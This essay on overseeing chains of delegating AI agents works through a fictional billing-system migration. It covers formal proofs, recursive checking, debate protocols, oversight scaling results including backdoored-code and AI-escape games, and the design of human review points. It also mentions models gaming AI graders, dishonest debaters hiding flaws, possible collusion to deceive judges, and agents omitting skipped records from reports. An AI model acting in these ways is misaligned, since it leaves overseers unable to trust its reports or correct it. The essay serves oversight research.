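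Delegation may erode the knowledge people need for such reviews. If agents write most of the code, developers get less practice at writing it and know less about how it works. Interviews with 17 people can't establish whether their skills have declined, but after agents have maintained the firm's billing program for three years, there may be nobody left who remembers why it sends payment reminders.

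### Too little time or too little knowledge

A reviewer can miss a mistake for lack of time or knowledge. Even if they know about the scanned invoices, they may not reach the relevant contract before the switch-over. Without that knowledge, they could read every contract twice and still approve the plan.

Better tools can save time. Mittal and colleagues suggest grouping an agent's actions by goal and sub-goal instead of chronologically, so that users can more easily see which part of the task each action belongs to. If such a display reduced the reading time per task from three minutes to one, a reviewer could read 156 tasks in 2.6 hours and 3,906 tasks in 65 hours. But another level of delegation makes these graphs about five times larger, which more than cancels the gain.

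The firm could also add reviewers. Five people could read 3,906 tasks in about a week at the original speed, but each would see only a fifth of the graph, and someone would still have to judge how the parts fit together.

Neither change would tell a reviewer that the scanned invoices exist. A tool can help only if it asks the reviewer about assumptions the agent would otherwise leave unstated. In the aquarium task, only two participants noticed the agent's assumption that they didn't live in Washington state, where residents pay different prices. If the agent had listed that assumption, any participant could have checked it. If the billing plan stated where the agent assumed the invoices were, a finance clerk could correct it, but a manager who had never heard of the scanned files still couldn't.

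The firm can test whether reviewers are limited more by time or by their ability to recognize mistakes. It can plant known mistakes in a copy of a finished graph and give some reviewers twice as much time as others. If the extra time helps them find more mistakes, faster tools or more reviewers are worth paying for. If it doesn't, the firm needs reviewers who know the billing system better, or checks that don't depend on a reviewer noticing the problem.

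## Checking delegated work with tests, proofs and other AI systems

A script that compares checksums finds a damaged invoice even if nobody at the firm understands the billing system, and checking 2 million invoices takes no more of a person's time than checking 200. But a test covers only the cases it runs. If an agent tests the adapted billing program on last month's 3,000 orders, the firm knows that those orders produce correct invoices, but the first refund may still produce a wrong one.

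A formal proof can cover every case. It is a chain of logical steps, written so that a computer can check each one, which shows that a program has a stated property for all permitted inputs. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, describes the difference in terms of logic: testing makes "exists" claims and proofs make "for all" claims. A test of the program that imports invoice amounts might show that 4990 cents become €49.90. A proof could show that the conversion is right for every whole number of cents c:

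for all c: import(c) = c / 100

The firm doesn't have to trust the agent that writes the proof. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and forces the agent to try again, so it doesn't matter if the model makes things up along the way. Tests don't offer the same protection, because an agent that chooses its own tests can choose easy ones.

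### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Few firms have used formal proofs, because writing them took experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries of reusable code.

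The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs large numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. Claude turned the existing tests, which try many inputs, into formal statements about all inputs up to a certain size. It then had to prove these statements for the compiled program, the version that the computer runs. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. While writing the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the original tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

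The guarantees are narrower than "123 verified libraries" suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the limits:

- **Entry points:** the proofs cover 239 test programs that call the libraries, so they don't cover every way of using a library.
- **Inputs:** each input must be smaller than 64 MB.
- **Property:** the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. It may still return a wrong answer.
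- **Environment:** the proofs concern a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, and a real machine may differ from the model.

Some of these limits are already loosening. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression library, follows the published standard for its format. Proving that the results are correct is stronger than proving the absence of crashes. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof of the complete behaviour of a Linux program on x86, a much more widely used processor type that is also harder to model.

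### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker doesn't check whether the proven statement is the one the firm needed. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes writing the specification and choosing the assumptions behind it. In the billing move, an agent could prove that the importer stores every amount correctly if the file contains amounts in euros. The proof would be valid, but customers would still receive invoices for 100 times what they owe, because the exporter writes amounts in cents.

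A program can also satisfy a specification for a useless reason. Suppose an agent proves that the program copies every invoice marked "valid" without error. If a bug prevents the program from marking any invoice as valid, the proof still holds even though nothing gets copied. Keles notes that people used to assume a "formally verified" program had passed a meaningful test, because the few researchers who did such work had reputations to protect. That assumption is no longer safe when an agent can produce proofs in bulk. Keles therefore wants people to name the properties proved and list everything the proof assumes.

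Someone at the firm, or an agent that didn't write the program, should therefore read the specification, which may be a page long even if the proof has 600,000 lines. But no specification of the program can establish that the inventory includes the scanned invoices, because that is a fact about the firm's folders.

### More tasks that an agent can safely hand over

Faster proofs also change how an agent should split its work. Under the contract-first rule of Tomašev and colleagues, an agent may delegate a task only if its result can be checked precisely and affordably. Otherwise, the agent must split the task further. When proofs took years, no firm could afford one for the part of its program that records payments. If an agent can now prove in a day that the program never records a payment twice and never changes an amount, the payments part can remain a single task, and the graph has fewer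 contracts for people to read. Proofs don't help with the requirement that monthly reports have a clear layout, because nobody can define "clear" in a formula.

When every part of a task has an exact statement, as in mathematics, a program can check work that would be impractical for a person to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of the theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Reading those theorems alone, at three minutes each, would take a person about 37 working weeks. Instead, a reader can check the final statement and the definitions it uses and leave the rest to the proof checker.

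The checker confirms each intermediate theorem and that together they imply the final one. The second step is an automated version of checking that sub-contracts refine their parent's contract. In the billing move, a program can make this check for minutes of downtime and units of currency, but most of the contracts are in English, so another agent or a person has to judge whether the results are good enough.

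### Each parent checks its own children

The simplest way to organise these judgements is recursive checking. Each agent verifies the results of the sub-agents it started, combines them and reports to its own parent, which does the same. In the full tree of 156 tasks, 31 agents check five results each, for a total of 155 checks, but the manager or orchestrator at the top handles only five. The load on each checker stays the same however deep the tree gets.

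An error in a leaf of this tree has to pass three checks before it reaches the top. If each check misses 20% of errors and the misses are independent, the share that passes all three is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 = 0.8%

If all three checks fail on the same cases, the second and third add nothing, and 20% of errors still get through. Real checkers probably lie somewhere in between. Suppose 10% of errors are invisible to every checker, and each check independently misses one in nine of the others. Each check still misses 20% overall, as before:

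| How the misses overlap | Errors out of 1,000 that pass all three checks |
|---|---|
| Independent | 8 |
| Half of each checker's misses are shared by all | 101 |
| All misses are shared | 200 |

In the middle case, a fourth check would only reduce the errors from 101 to 100, because none of the checkers can detect the errors that remain.

Recursive checking easily produces such errors. A parent compares each result with a contract it wrote. If the contract includes an instruction to skip unreadable invoices, the parent will accept a result without them. Checkers that run on the same model may also miss the same errors, since copies of a model tend to make similar choices. Checkers higher up also see less, because the first reads the result itself but the next may see only a summary. If the three checks therefore miss 20%, 60% and 90% of errors, 10.8% get through all three even when the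 misses are independent.

The firm can plant errors to measure how often two checkers miss the same ones. Suppose each checker misses 20 out of 100 planted errors. If their misses are independent, both should miss about four of the same errors. If they share 15 misses, the second checker is finding only five errors that the first one missed, and the firm would do better to replace it with a check that uses different evidence. For example, a script could compare what each customer owes in the two systems, while an agent reads the code and a finance clerk looks through a few invoices.

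More checks also reject more correct work. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of correct results, a correct result has about a 14% chance of failing at least one of three independent checks, and someone then has to spend time looking for a mistake that doesn't exist.

### Answering a large question through small ones

Recursive checking relies on small judgements adding up to a sound judgement of the whole. AI safety researchers call this idea factored cognition. A person or model answers a question too large to handle at once by combining the answers to smaller questions. Factored cognition matters for scalable oversight, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes as designing ways for a weaker system to reliably supervise a stronger one.

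Paul Christiano and colleagues turned the idea into a training method, iterated amplification, in 2018. It repeats three steps:

1. A person receives a difficult question, splits it into sub-questions and gives these to copies of an AI model.
2. The person combines the copies' answers into an answer to the original question.
3. Training teaches a new model to produce such combined answers directly, and the person then works with copies of the new model.

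Each round adds a level to the tree of questions that the model approximates. If the person always asks five sub-questions, the tree contains 781 questions after four rounds, although the person never combines more than five answers at a time. But each new model imitates the combined answers imperfectly, and its mistakes carry over into the next round.

OpenAI tested a related procedure in 2021 by summarising whole books. A version of GPT-3 summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary was left. People could judge each step without having read the book, by comparing a summary with the text it was made from. The method produced sensible summaries, but only about 5% matched the quality of summaries written by people.

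Current models can read many novels in one go, unlike GPT-3, but splitting a book into parts can still lose important details. A detail in chapter 2 may matter only because of something that happens in chapter 30, and whoever summarises chapter 2 has no reason to keep it. Checking each summary against the text it summarises wouldn't reveal the loss, because each may be a fair account of that text.

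The manager would face the same difficulty with the question "Are all the invoices in the new database?" An agent could ask whether the inventory matches the old database, whether every record in the inventory reached the new database, and whether the amounts are right. The correct answer to all three questions could be yes even though the scanned invoices are still missing.

### Debate along one path of the tree

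In amplification, the judge relies on whoever chose the sub-questions. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds an opponent with a reason to find omissions. One AI system makes a claim and splits it into sub-claims. A second system picks the sub-claim it considers false, the first system splits that one, and they repeat this until a claim is small enough for a person to judge.

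*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system submits a large change to a program, and a second objects that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes one step, a call to a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the firm's live system runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up the version number, without having to understand the whole change.

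The judge reads only one path from the top of the tree to the bottom, which saves a great deal of time. If each task splits into five and there are five levels below the top task, the tree contains 3,906 tasks. Reading them all at three minutes each takes 195 hours, while reading the six tasks on one path takes 18 minutes. A sixth level would increase the tree to 19,531 tasks but add only three minutes to the path. If the debaters instead halve a calculation each round, they need about 20 rounds to narrow a million steps down to one.

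This works because correctly splitting a false claim always produces at least one false sub-claim. An honest opponent can follow the false sub-claims down until it reaches an error the judge can plainly see. If the original claim is true and correctly split, the opponent has no false sub-claim to pick. The opponent searches for the error outside the judge's view, using its own computing time, but it has to know which sub-claim is false.

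### A flaw that nobody can locate

In 2020, Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater exploits this requirement. The debater splits an easy question into sub-claims so difficult that neither side can tell which one is false, even though both know that one must be.

A dishonest debater can split a false claim into sub-claims in such a way that its opponent can't find the false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose x is the product of two large primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that x isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals, and claims that no interval contains a factor. To win, the opponent has to name an interval that does. If x is 8,633, the opponent can try small numbers until it finds 89. If x has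 600 digits, no published method would find a factor in any reasonable time, so the opponent can't name the interval, and the judge hears a series of confident answers with no visible mistake.

Obfuscated arguments can also arise outside mathematics and without deliberate trickery, as they did in Barnes's earlier experiments with debate. In the billing move, suppose the new system's monthly total is €49.90 too low and the debaters have broken down the program's work through five levels, splitting each claim into five sub-claims. The opponent knows that something is wrong but not where. If it guesses at every level, its chance of reaching the one faulty leaf is (1/5)⁵, or 1 in 3,125.

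One earlier solution, by Brown-Cohen and others in 2024, was to give up recursion. The debater must then write out the complete argument in advance, which for a program means explaining how and why every piece of the code works. The opponent can win, but the debaters no longer save effort by examining only a small part of the argument.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion but no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. The system that makes the claim is the prover, and its opponent is the estimator:

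1. The estimator gives a probability that the prover's original claim is true.
2. The prover splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims.
4. The prover selects a sub-claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. The two repeat steps 2 to 4 on that sub-claim, until a person can judge the result directly.

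In the last round, the prover's reward is:

reward = a × (o − p)

Here p is the estimator's probability, o is 1 if the person finds the claim true and 0 if not, and a is 1 if the prover said "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". If the estimator gave a 30% probability to a claim the person finds true, and the prover said this was too low, the prover gains 0.7 and the estimator loses 0.7. Earlier rounds are scored similarly, but they compare the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the sub-claims.

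If a flaw is hidden in one of five sub-claims and nobody knows which one is false, the estimator can now give each a 20% chance of being false. The prover will probably select a true one, for which the estimate is wrong by only 20 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error is at most 4 points. So the prover gains very little by hiding the flaw, and its reward depends mainly on how often its original claims are true.

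Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can do this with not much more computation than the prover uses. One factor in their bound is 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. This factor is about 33,000 for five sub-claims and over a billion for ten, so the method needs each split to have few sub-claims.

### The stability condition

Spreading doubt can also defeat a true claim. An estimator that gives every sub-claim a small chance of being false can make a long argument look doubtful, even if each step is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the sub-claims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each sub-claim's answer changes with a probability of at most ε, then:

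probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

The smaller ρ is, the more stable the argument. The paper's example is a claim that most studies support a drug. Suppose 400 out of 600 do. The majority would disappear if 100 of those 400 were wrong. If someone overturned 100 of them at random, each would have a one in four chance of being chosen and the conclusion would certainly change, so ρ is 4. It would still be 4 with 6,000 studies if the same proportion supported the drug.

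The claim "No invoice is missing" is different because a single missing invoice makes it false. If a prover splits it into five claims about five groups of invoices, a 1% doubt about each can produce a 5% doubt about the whole, so ρ is 5, the highest value possible for five sub-claims. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth. At depth five, this is 1/64 if ρ is 2 but 1/15,625 if ρ is 5. The estimator needs so much computation to detect differences that small that the method loses its advantage over checking the complete argument.

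The prover can sometimes make an argument more stable by including overlapping evidence. In the programming example, it would supply enough tests to show that the program probably works, even if any single test proves little. For the invoices, it could combine the record count with the bank's payment records and the total each customer owes, so that an invoice missing from one source would show up in another.

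If the prover can't find a stable argument, the judge may reject a true claim. A false claim can't gain from instability in the same way, so the method errs toward rejecting claims. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 revision corrects. The theorem also assumes that an honest prover can answer all of its own sub-claims and that the person at the end judges correctly.

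### How oversight changes as the systems get stronger

Proofs about debate describe the best strategies available, but a firm would have to use actual models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well models of different abilities oversee one another in four games. They rated each model with Elo scores, which chess players use to predict results. For an overseer with score G and an opponent with score H, the overseer's chance of winning is:

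1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

If the opponent is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins one game in eleven. A model's score in a particular game can differ from its general score, though, so some games favour the overseer. Engels and colleagues used the measured scores to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the opponent is 400 points stronger in general ability:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
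|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debating models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a harmful function hidden in a short program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The estimates allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Adding steps narrows the gap between the two models in each step, but every step has to succeed. Two steps that each succeed 72% of the time both succeed only 52% of the time.

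Even the figure for debate is modest, since a judge guessing at random would get a single two-sided debate right half the time. More encouragingly, on three of the four sets of questions, stronger judges did better and stronger debaters were no better at misleading them, so a firm could gain from using its best model as the judge. With hidden code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, but stronger attackers gained mostly by writing harmful functions that worked rather than by hiding them better.

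The models are from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are out of date. The debates also assumed that the two debaters would argue against each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. On the other hand, the games may make oversight look harder than it would be in the billing move, because the overseer faces an opponent that is trying to win, while most mistakes in the billing move would be accidental.

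### Judging work that has no right answer

Debate judges can be scored because the questions have known answers, but much delegated work, such as a project plan, has no known answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge such work by asking them which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. The paper estimates that other researchers would agree with them on 77%.

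The human figure comes from pairs of proposals on which people were likely to agree. At first, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After they discussed their differences in pairs, agreement rose to 68% for judgements they said they were strongly confident in. The benchmark keeps only those confident judgements, and only when the researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points out of five.

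Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the 77% agreement figure usually comes from comparing one person's score for the first with another person's score for the second. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The margin of error for each model is about 10 points either way, so the comparison is weak evidence about which model is best, but it does show a gap between the models and the researchers.

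Thinking for longer helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting. Baig and colleagues also found that reversing the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs where both proposals answered the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs.

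The second habit is a particular risk in a task graph, where an agent judges results against a contract. It might choose a report layout that repeats the contract's wording over one that the finance team can read. Agents doing the work may also learn to exploit such preferences. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

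Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of agents, but they performed near chance on TASTE. The firm therefore can't assume that an agent skilled at a task will judge other agents' work well.

Results also vary with the kind of comparison. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, compared with 60% overall. The firm should test an AI judge on the kind of decisions it will make. It could collect 100 pairs of old report layouts for which it knows the finance team's preference and see how often the model picks the same one. It should show the model each pair in both orders, as *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) does in its tests of 14 models, and count an answer as correct only if the model makes the right choice both times. A model that guesses at random would then score about 25%, and one that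 always picks the first layout would score zero.

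## Choosing which decisions people review

The best AI judge of research proposals matched experts only 60% of the time, so a firm will still want people to make some decisions. A manager with one free hour can read about 20 of 156 tasks at three minutes each. The best tasks to read are those where a review would prevent the largest loss.

### Loss prevented per minute

A review prevents a loss only if the task contains a fault and the reviewer catches it. The average loss prevented per minute is therefore:

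value = (chance of a fault × loss × chance of catching it) / minutes

With invented figures for the billing move, this gives:

| Task | Chance of a fault | Loss | Chance of catching it | Minutes | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-over | 5% | €200,000 | 60% | 20 | €300 |
| Schema translation | 10% | €50,000 | 50% | 30 | €83 |
| A routine leaf | 2% | €500 | 70% | 3 | €2 |

Reviewing the first two tasks takes 50 minutes and prevents an average loss of €8,500, compared with €140 for an hour spent reviewing 20 routine leaf tasks.

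The loss has to include damage to later tasks. Every other task depends directly or indirectly on the inventory, even though it looks routine. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it omits invoices worth €100,000. A finance clerk who has a 40% chance of noticing this in ten minutes prevents an expected loss of €400 per minute of review, which is more than reviewing the switch-over prevents. An outsider with a 2% chance of noticing in the same time prevents only €20 per minute. The ranking of decisions therefore depends on who reviews them.

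Reviewing an important task a second time can prevent more loss per minute than reviewing another task for the first time. After one review of the switch-over, the remaining average loss is €4,000. If a second reviewer spends another 20 minutes on it and catches more than 42% of the faults that the first one missed, that prevents more loss per minute than reviewing the schema.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, use a similar formula, but it replaces the chance of catching an error with the chance of correcting it. They simulated the review of 720 AI answers, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to check 144. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by the full formula selected almost the same number of wrong answers. But the available evidence was enough to correct about 102 of the wrong answers selected by the formula, compared with 43 of those selected by risk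 alone.

The formula also left unreviewed all 60 answers that overstated the scope of their evidence, because such errors are hard to correct. It similarly gives a low rank to serious faults that a reviewer is unlikely to catch, so the firm needs a different reviewer or check for those faults.

Sorting by value per minute is also only an approximation when reviews differ in length. With 30 minutes available, it picks the switch-over, worth €6,000, over a 30-minute review worth €7,500. Finding the best combination is a knapsack problem.

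### Five review points

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action in a long chain. It recommends decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. A firm could use five:

| Review point | What the person should see | Example from the billing move |
|---|---|---|
| The first split | The original goal, the sub-contracts and what each one assumes | The inventory covers only the old database |
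| An irreversible action | The exact action, its consequences and the evidence that it is safe | Deleting the old database |
| A change to a contract or the graph | The old and new versions side by side, the reason, and the tasks affected | "Copy every record" becomes "skip any that don't convert" |
| A request for more budget or authority | What the agent has used and achieved, and what happens if the answer is no | The copying agent asks for 50,000 more tokens |
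| A random sample of the rest | The contract, the result and the original records | One of the 200 table copies |

The first split is worth reviewing because it is easy to change before any agent has started. Reviewers can also see which tasks have no objective test, such as the layout of the monthly reports. Tomasev and Yadav (2026), in *How agents can delegate better*, argue that identifying these tasks helps a firm decide where to spend human time.

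Changes need a filter, as agents' questions do. The firm could send a change to a person only if it weakens a requirement or affects another branch, and let the parent agent decide the rest. Software can detect a deleted condition or a higher limit, but another agent would have to judge whether new wording weakens a requirement.

A request for more budget can be a sign of a problem that more budget won't fix. Tomašev and colleagues list overspending, failed checks and unresponsive sub-agents among the events that should make a delegating agent reconsider its plan. If the copying agent has spent most of its tokens retrying 12 unreadable invoices, the manager needs to decide what to do about the invoices, because approving more tokens would only lead to more retries.

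Work needs to stop at only some of the five points. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes approval before an action, review afterwards, and escalation after a warning sign. Irreversible actions need approval first, but a person can check a randomly chosen table copy while the other agents keep working. The firm can also combine related requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for one decision on a batch of actions or a whole plan, so the manager could review the 12 invoices as a single question.

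### What to show before an irreversible action

An agent's request can look harmless when the problem lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies individual invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the request doesn't mention the rows.

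Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact action, original restrictions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
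| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence linked to its evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of reorganising it is less certain. Unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the last display than with the one before it, after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of those displays. They also refused more harmless requests as the displays became more detailed, and in the billing move a mistaken refusal could delay the switch-over.

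Before the deletion, the manager should see a sentence such as "This deletes the only copy of 12 invoices", with a link to those invoices. If the request is only "Delete the old database?", the manager has to find this out on their own.

The statement has to come from a reliable source. The volunteers received correct statements, but when Hossain and colleagues tested the software meant to produce them, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations and would have given a reviewer no warning about the rest. The software also distinguishes "allowed" from "unknown", so that missing evidence doesn't look like a successful check.

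The system must also follow the person's answer. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a spacecraft control system in which a user selects "Reject" but the workflow submits the command anyway. In another scenario, an officer approves two cancellations and the agent carries out only one. A firm should test for both failures.

*Guarded Commits* (2026) places the approval directly before the irreversible step, so the step can't run without it. It also warns that a log may keep the decision but not the evidence the person saw. For the deletion, the firm should save the record counts alongside the manager's approval and ask the manager again if the counts change before the deletion starts.

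### Summaries that open into their evidence

A summary lets a reviewer follow one branch without reading the others. Suppose the manager sees "12 old invoices skipped" at the top of the billing graph. The manager can open that line to reach the copying agent's task, then the second agent's, then the third agent's, and finally the 12 records. Reading the four tasks on this path, including the top one, takes about 12 minutes, compared with 7.8 hours for all 156 tasks in a full tree.

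This works only if the first line mentions the skipped invoices. In the earlier example, the agents dropped them as they rewrote one another's reports. Software can prevent that by adding up the numbers itself:

skipped(task) = skipped by its own agent + Σ skipped(sub-task)

An agent can still report a wrong number, but no agent higher up can leave the number out.

The software of Hossain and colleagues applies a similar rule to files. If an agent reads files z₁ to zₖ and writes a new file z′, the record of origins L follows:

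L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The new file inherits the recorded origins of every file the agent read to make it, even if the agent copied nothing from some of them. This can cause false alarms, but the individual invoice rows stay in the new file's recorded history no matter how often an agent renames or summarises the file.

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe software that organises an agent's whole record. It groups each request with the actions and responses that followed, links related groups, and keeps the source location of every piece of evidence. It does this without a language model, so it can't invent events. The researchers then asked eight models to find decisions that a user should verify. In most tests, the models did better with the organised record than with the original.

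The models still missed a lot. On 100 real programming sessions, none scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures. A firm can use such a tool to suggest branches worth opening, but shouldn't assume the others are sound.

### Approving a graph that may change

Approving the first split is of little use if an agent can later replace it. Wei's structured-graph proposal of April 2026 therefore fixes the tasks and dependencies within each plan version. Changing them requires a new version, and the log records which version was in force for each action.

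When a task fails, the system first retries it, then adjusts its settings, and requests a new plan only if both fail. If a task waits too long for a person's answer, the system cancels it. This is a sensible default for deleting a database, because the deletion doesn't go ahead if nobody answers.

| | Fixed within each version | Revised as it runs |
|---|---|---|
| What an approval covers | All tasks and dependencies in that version | The graph at the time of approval |
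| After an unexpected discovery | A new version, which a person can review first | The agent changes the graph immediately |
| Finding out later what happened | The log gives the version behind each action | Someone needs a record of every change |

A fixed graph suits the switch-over, whose steps the firm knows beforehand, but it conflicts with recursive delegation. Wei excludes tasks that expand into new graphs during the work. The full tree of 156 tasks contains 31 splits, and each of the 30 after the first requires a change to the plan unless the planner worked it out in advance. Changing a single task's settings doesn't create a new version, so a reviewer who looks only at new versions could also miss that change.

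Wei designed an experiment with 50 tasks to test the proposal but did not run it or build a working system. The paper's survey of open-source projects found repeated failure loops in three of four systems with flexible graphs and in none of seven that followed explicit states and transitions. Wei acknowledges that this classification was subjective, and 11 projects are too few to establish whether explicit states and transitions prevent these loops.

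For long or uncertain tasks, by contrast, Tomašev and colleagues consider fixed plans insufficient and want people to step in as problems arise instead of at predefined checkpoints. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose a compromise in which the firm declares the checkpoints and permitted changes in advance, and software outside the agents enforces both. They built a prototype of parts of this design.

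For the billing move, the manager could fix the five sub-contracts and the order of the final steps. The agent that adapts the program could divide its work freely within its budget and permissions. If it needs to change the schema, which also affects the copying, it has to request a new version.

### What random checks can find

The ranking directs people to tasks that someone already considers risky. Random checks can find faults where nobody expected them. If a share f of a very large graph is faulty, the chance that n random checks all miss the faulty tasks is:

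(1 − f)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of meeting at least one fault when f is 2%, this must be at most 0.05:

0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

So the firm needs 149 checks. Common faults take far fewer:

| Share of tasks with a fault | Chance that 20 checks include one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 2% | 33% | 149 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |

In a graph of 3,906 tasks, 149 checks cover less than 4% of them. A single faulty task is much harder to find. In a graph of 156 tasks, n different checks have an n/156 chance of including it, so a 95% chance requires 149 checks, and the reviewer has to read nearly the whole graph. The number of checks is the same in both cases by coincidence.

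Both calculations assume the reviewer notices every fault in the tasks they check. If the reviewer notices only half, the large graph needs 299 checks instead of 149. In the small graph, even reading all 156 tasks gives a 50% chance of finding the single fault.

If people check a sample of 149 tasks and find no faults, they have good evidence that fewer than 2% of the graph's 3,906 tasks are faulty, but as many as 78 still could be. Sampling works best for mistakes that repeat, such as a misread date format that affects 20 of the 200 table copies.

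Sampling tasks also can't reveal a task that nobody created, such as copying the scanned invoices. The firm should therefore also sample from outside the graph, for example by choosing 20 customers and tracing their invoices from the firm's own files to the new database.

### When agents estimate their own risk

An agent's own estimate of the chance that its work contains a fault can mislead reviewers, because an agent that is confidently wrong will report a low risk. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested this with small models answering financial questions. When reviewers could check 20% of the answers, selecting them by signals in the models' output caught between 7 and 25% of the confident errors. Random selection would catch about 20%. Selecting answers by measurements of the models' internal activity caught 26 to 40%, but a firm that rents a model usually can't take those measurements.

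The firm can get all four numbers in the formula without asking the agent:

- **Loss:** the finance team sets minimum values, such as €200,000 for any action that deletes invoices.
- **Minutes:** the firm records how long earlier reviews took.
- **Chance of catching a fault:** the firm plants known faults and counts how many the reviewers find.
- **Chance of a fault:** random checks of similar tasks give a rate, which improves as the firm completes more projects.

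*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) first allocates a limited number of test runs using facts known beforehand, such as whether a task involves a payment or an irreversible action, then adjusts the allocation as results come in.

Rough estimates are often good enough to rank reviews. Reviewing the switch-over is worth almost 130 times as much per minute as reviewing the routine leaf, so even a tenfold error wouldn't reverse their order. But it is worth only 3.6 times as much as reviewing the schema translation. If an agent reported a 1% chance of a fault in the switch-over instead of 5%, the value of reviewing it would fall to €60 and the schema translation would come first. The firm should therefore require review of irreversible actions wherever they rank.

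### Faults that stay out of sight

Another drawback of having a person review the top of the graph is that they will often miss faults in the details. Both agents behind the mix-up of cents and euros could submit tidy reports, and a manager who reads only the five sub-contracts would have no reason to open either report.

Reviewing consequences helps because many small faults have visible effects. If the evidence for the switch-over includes what ten customers owe in each system, an invoice that grew from €49.90 to €4,990 stands out, and the reviewer can trace it to the importer without having to guess which of the 156 tasks is faulty.

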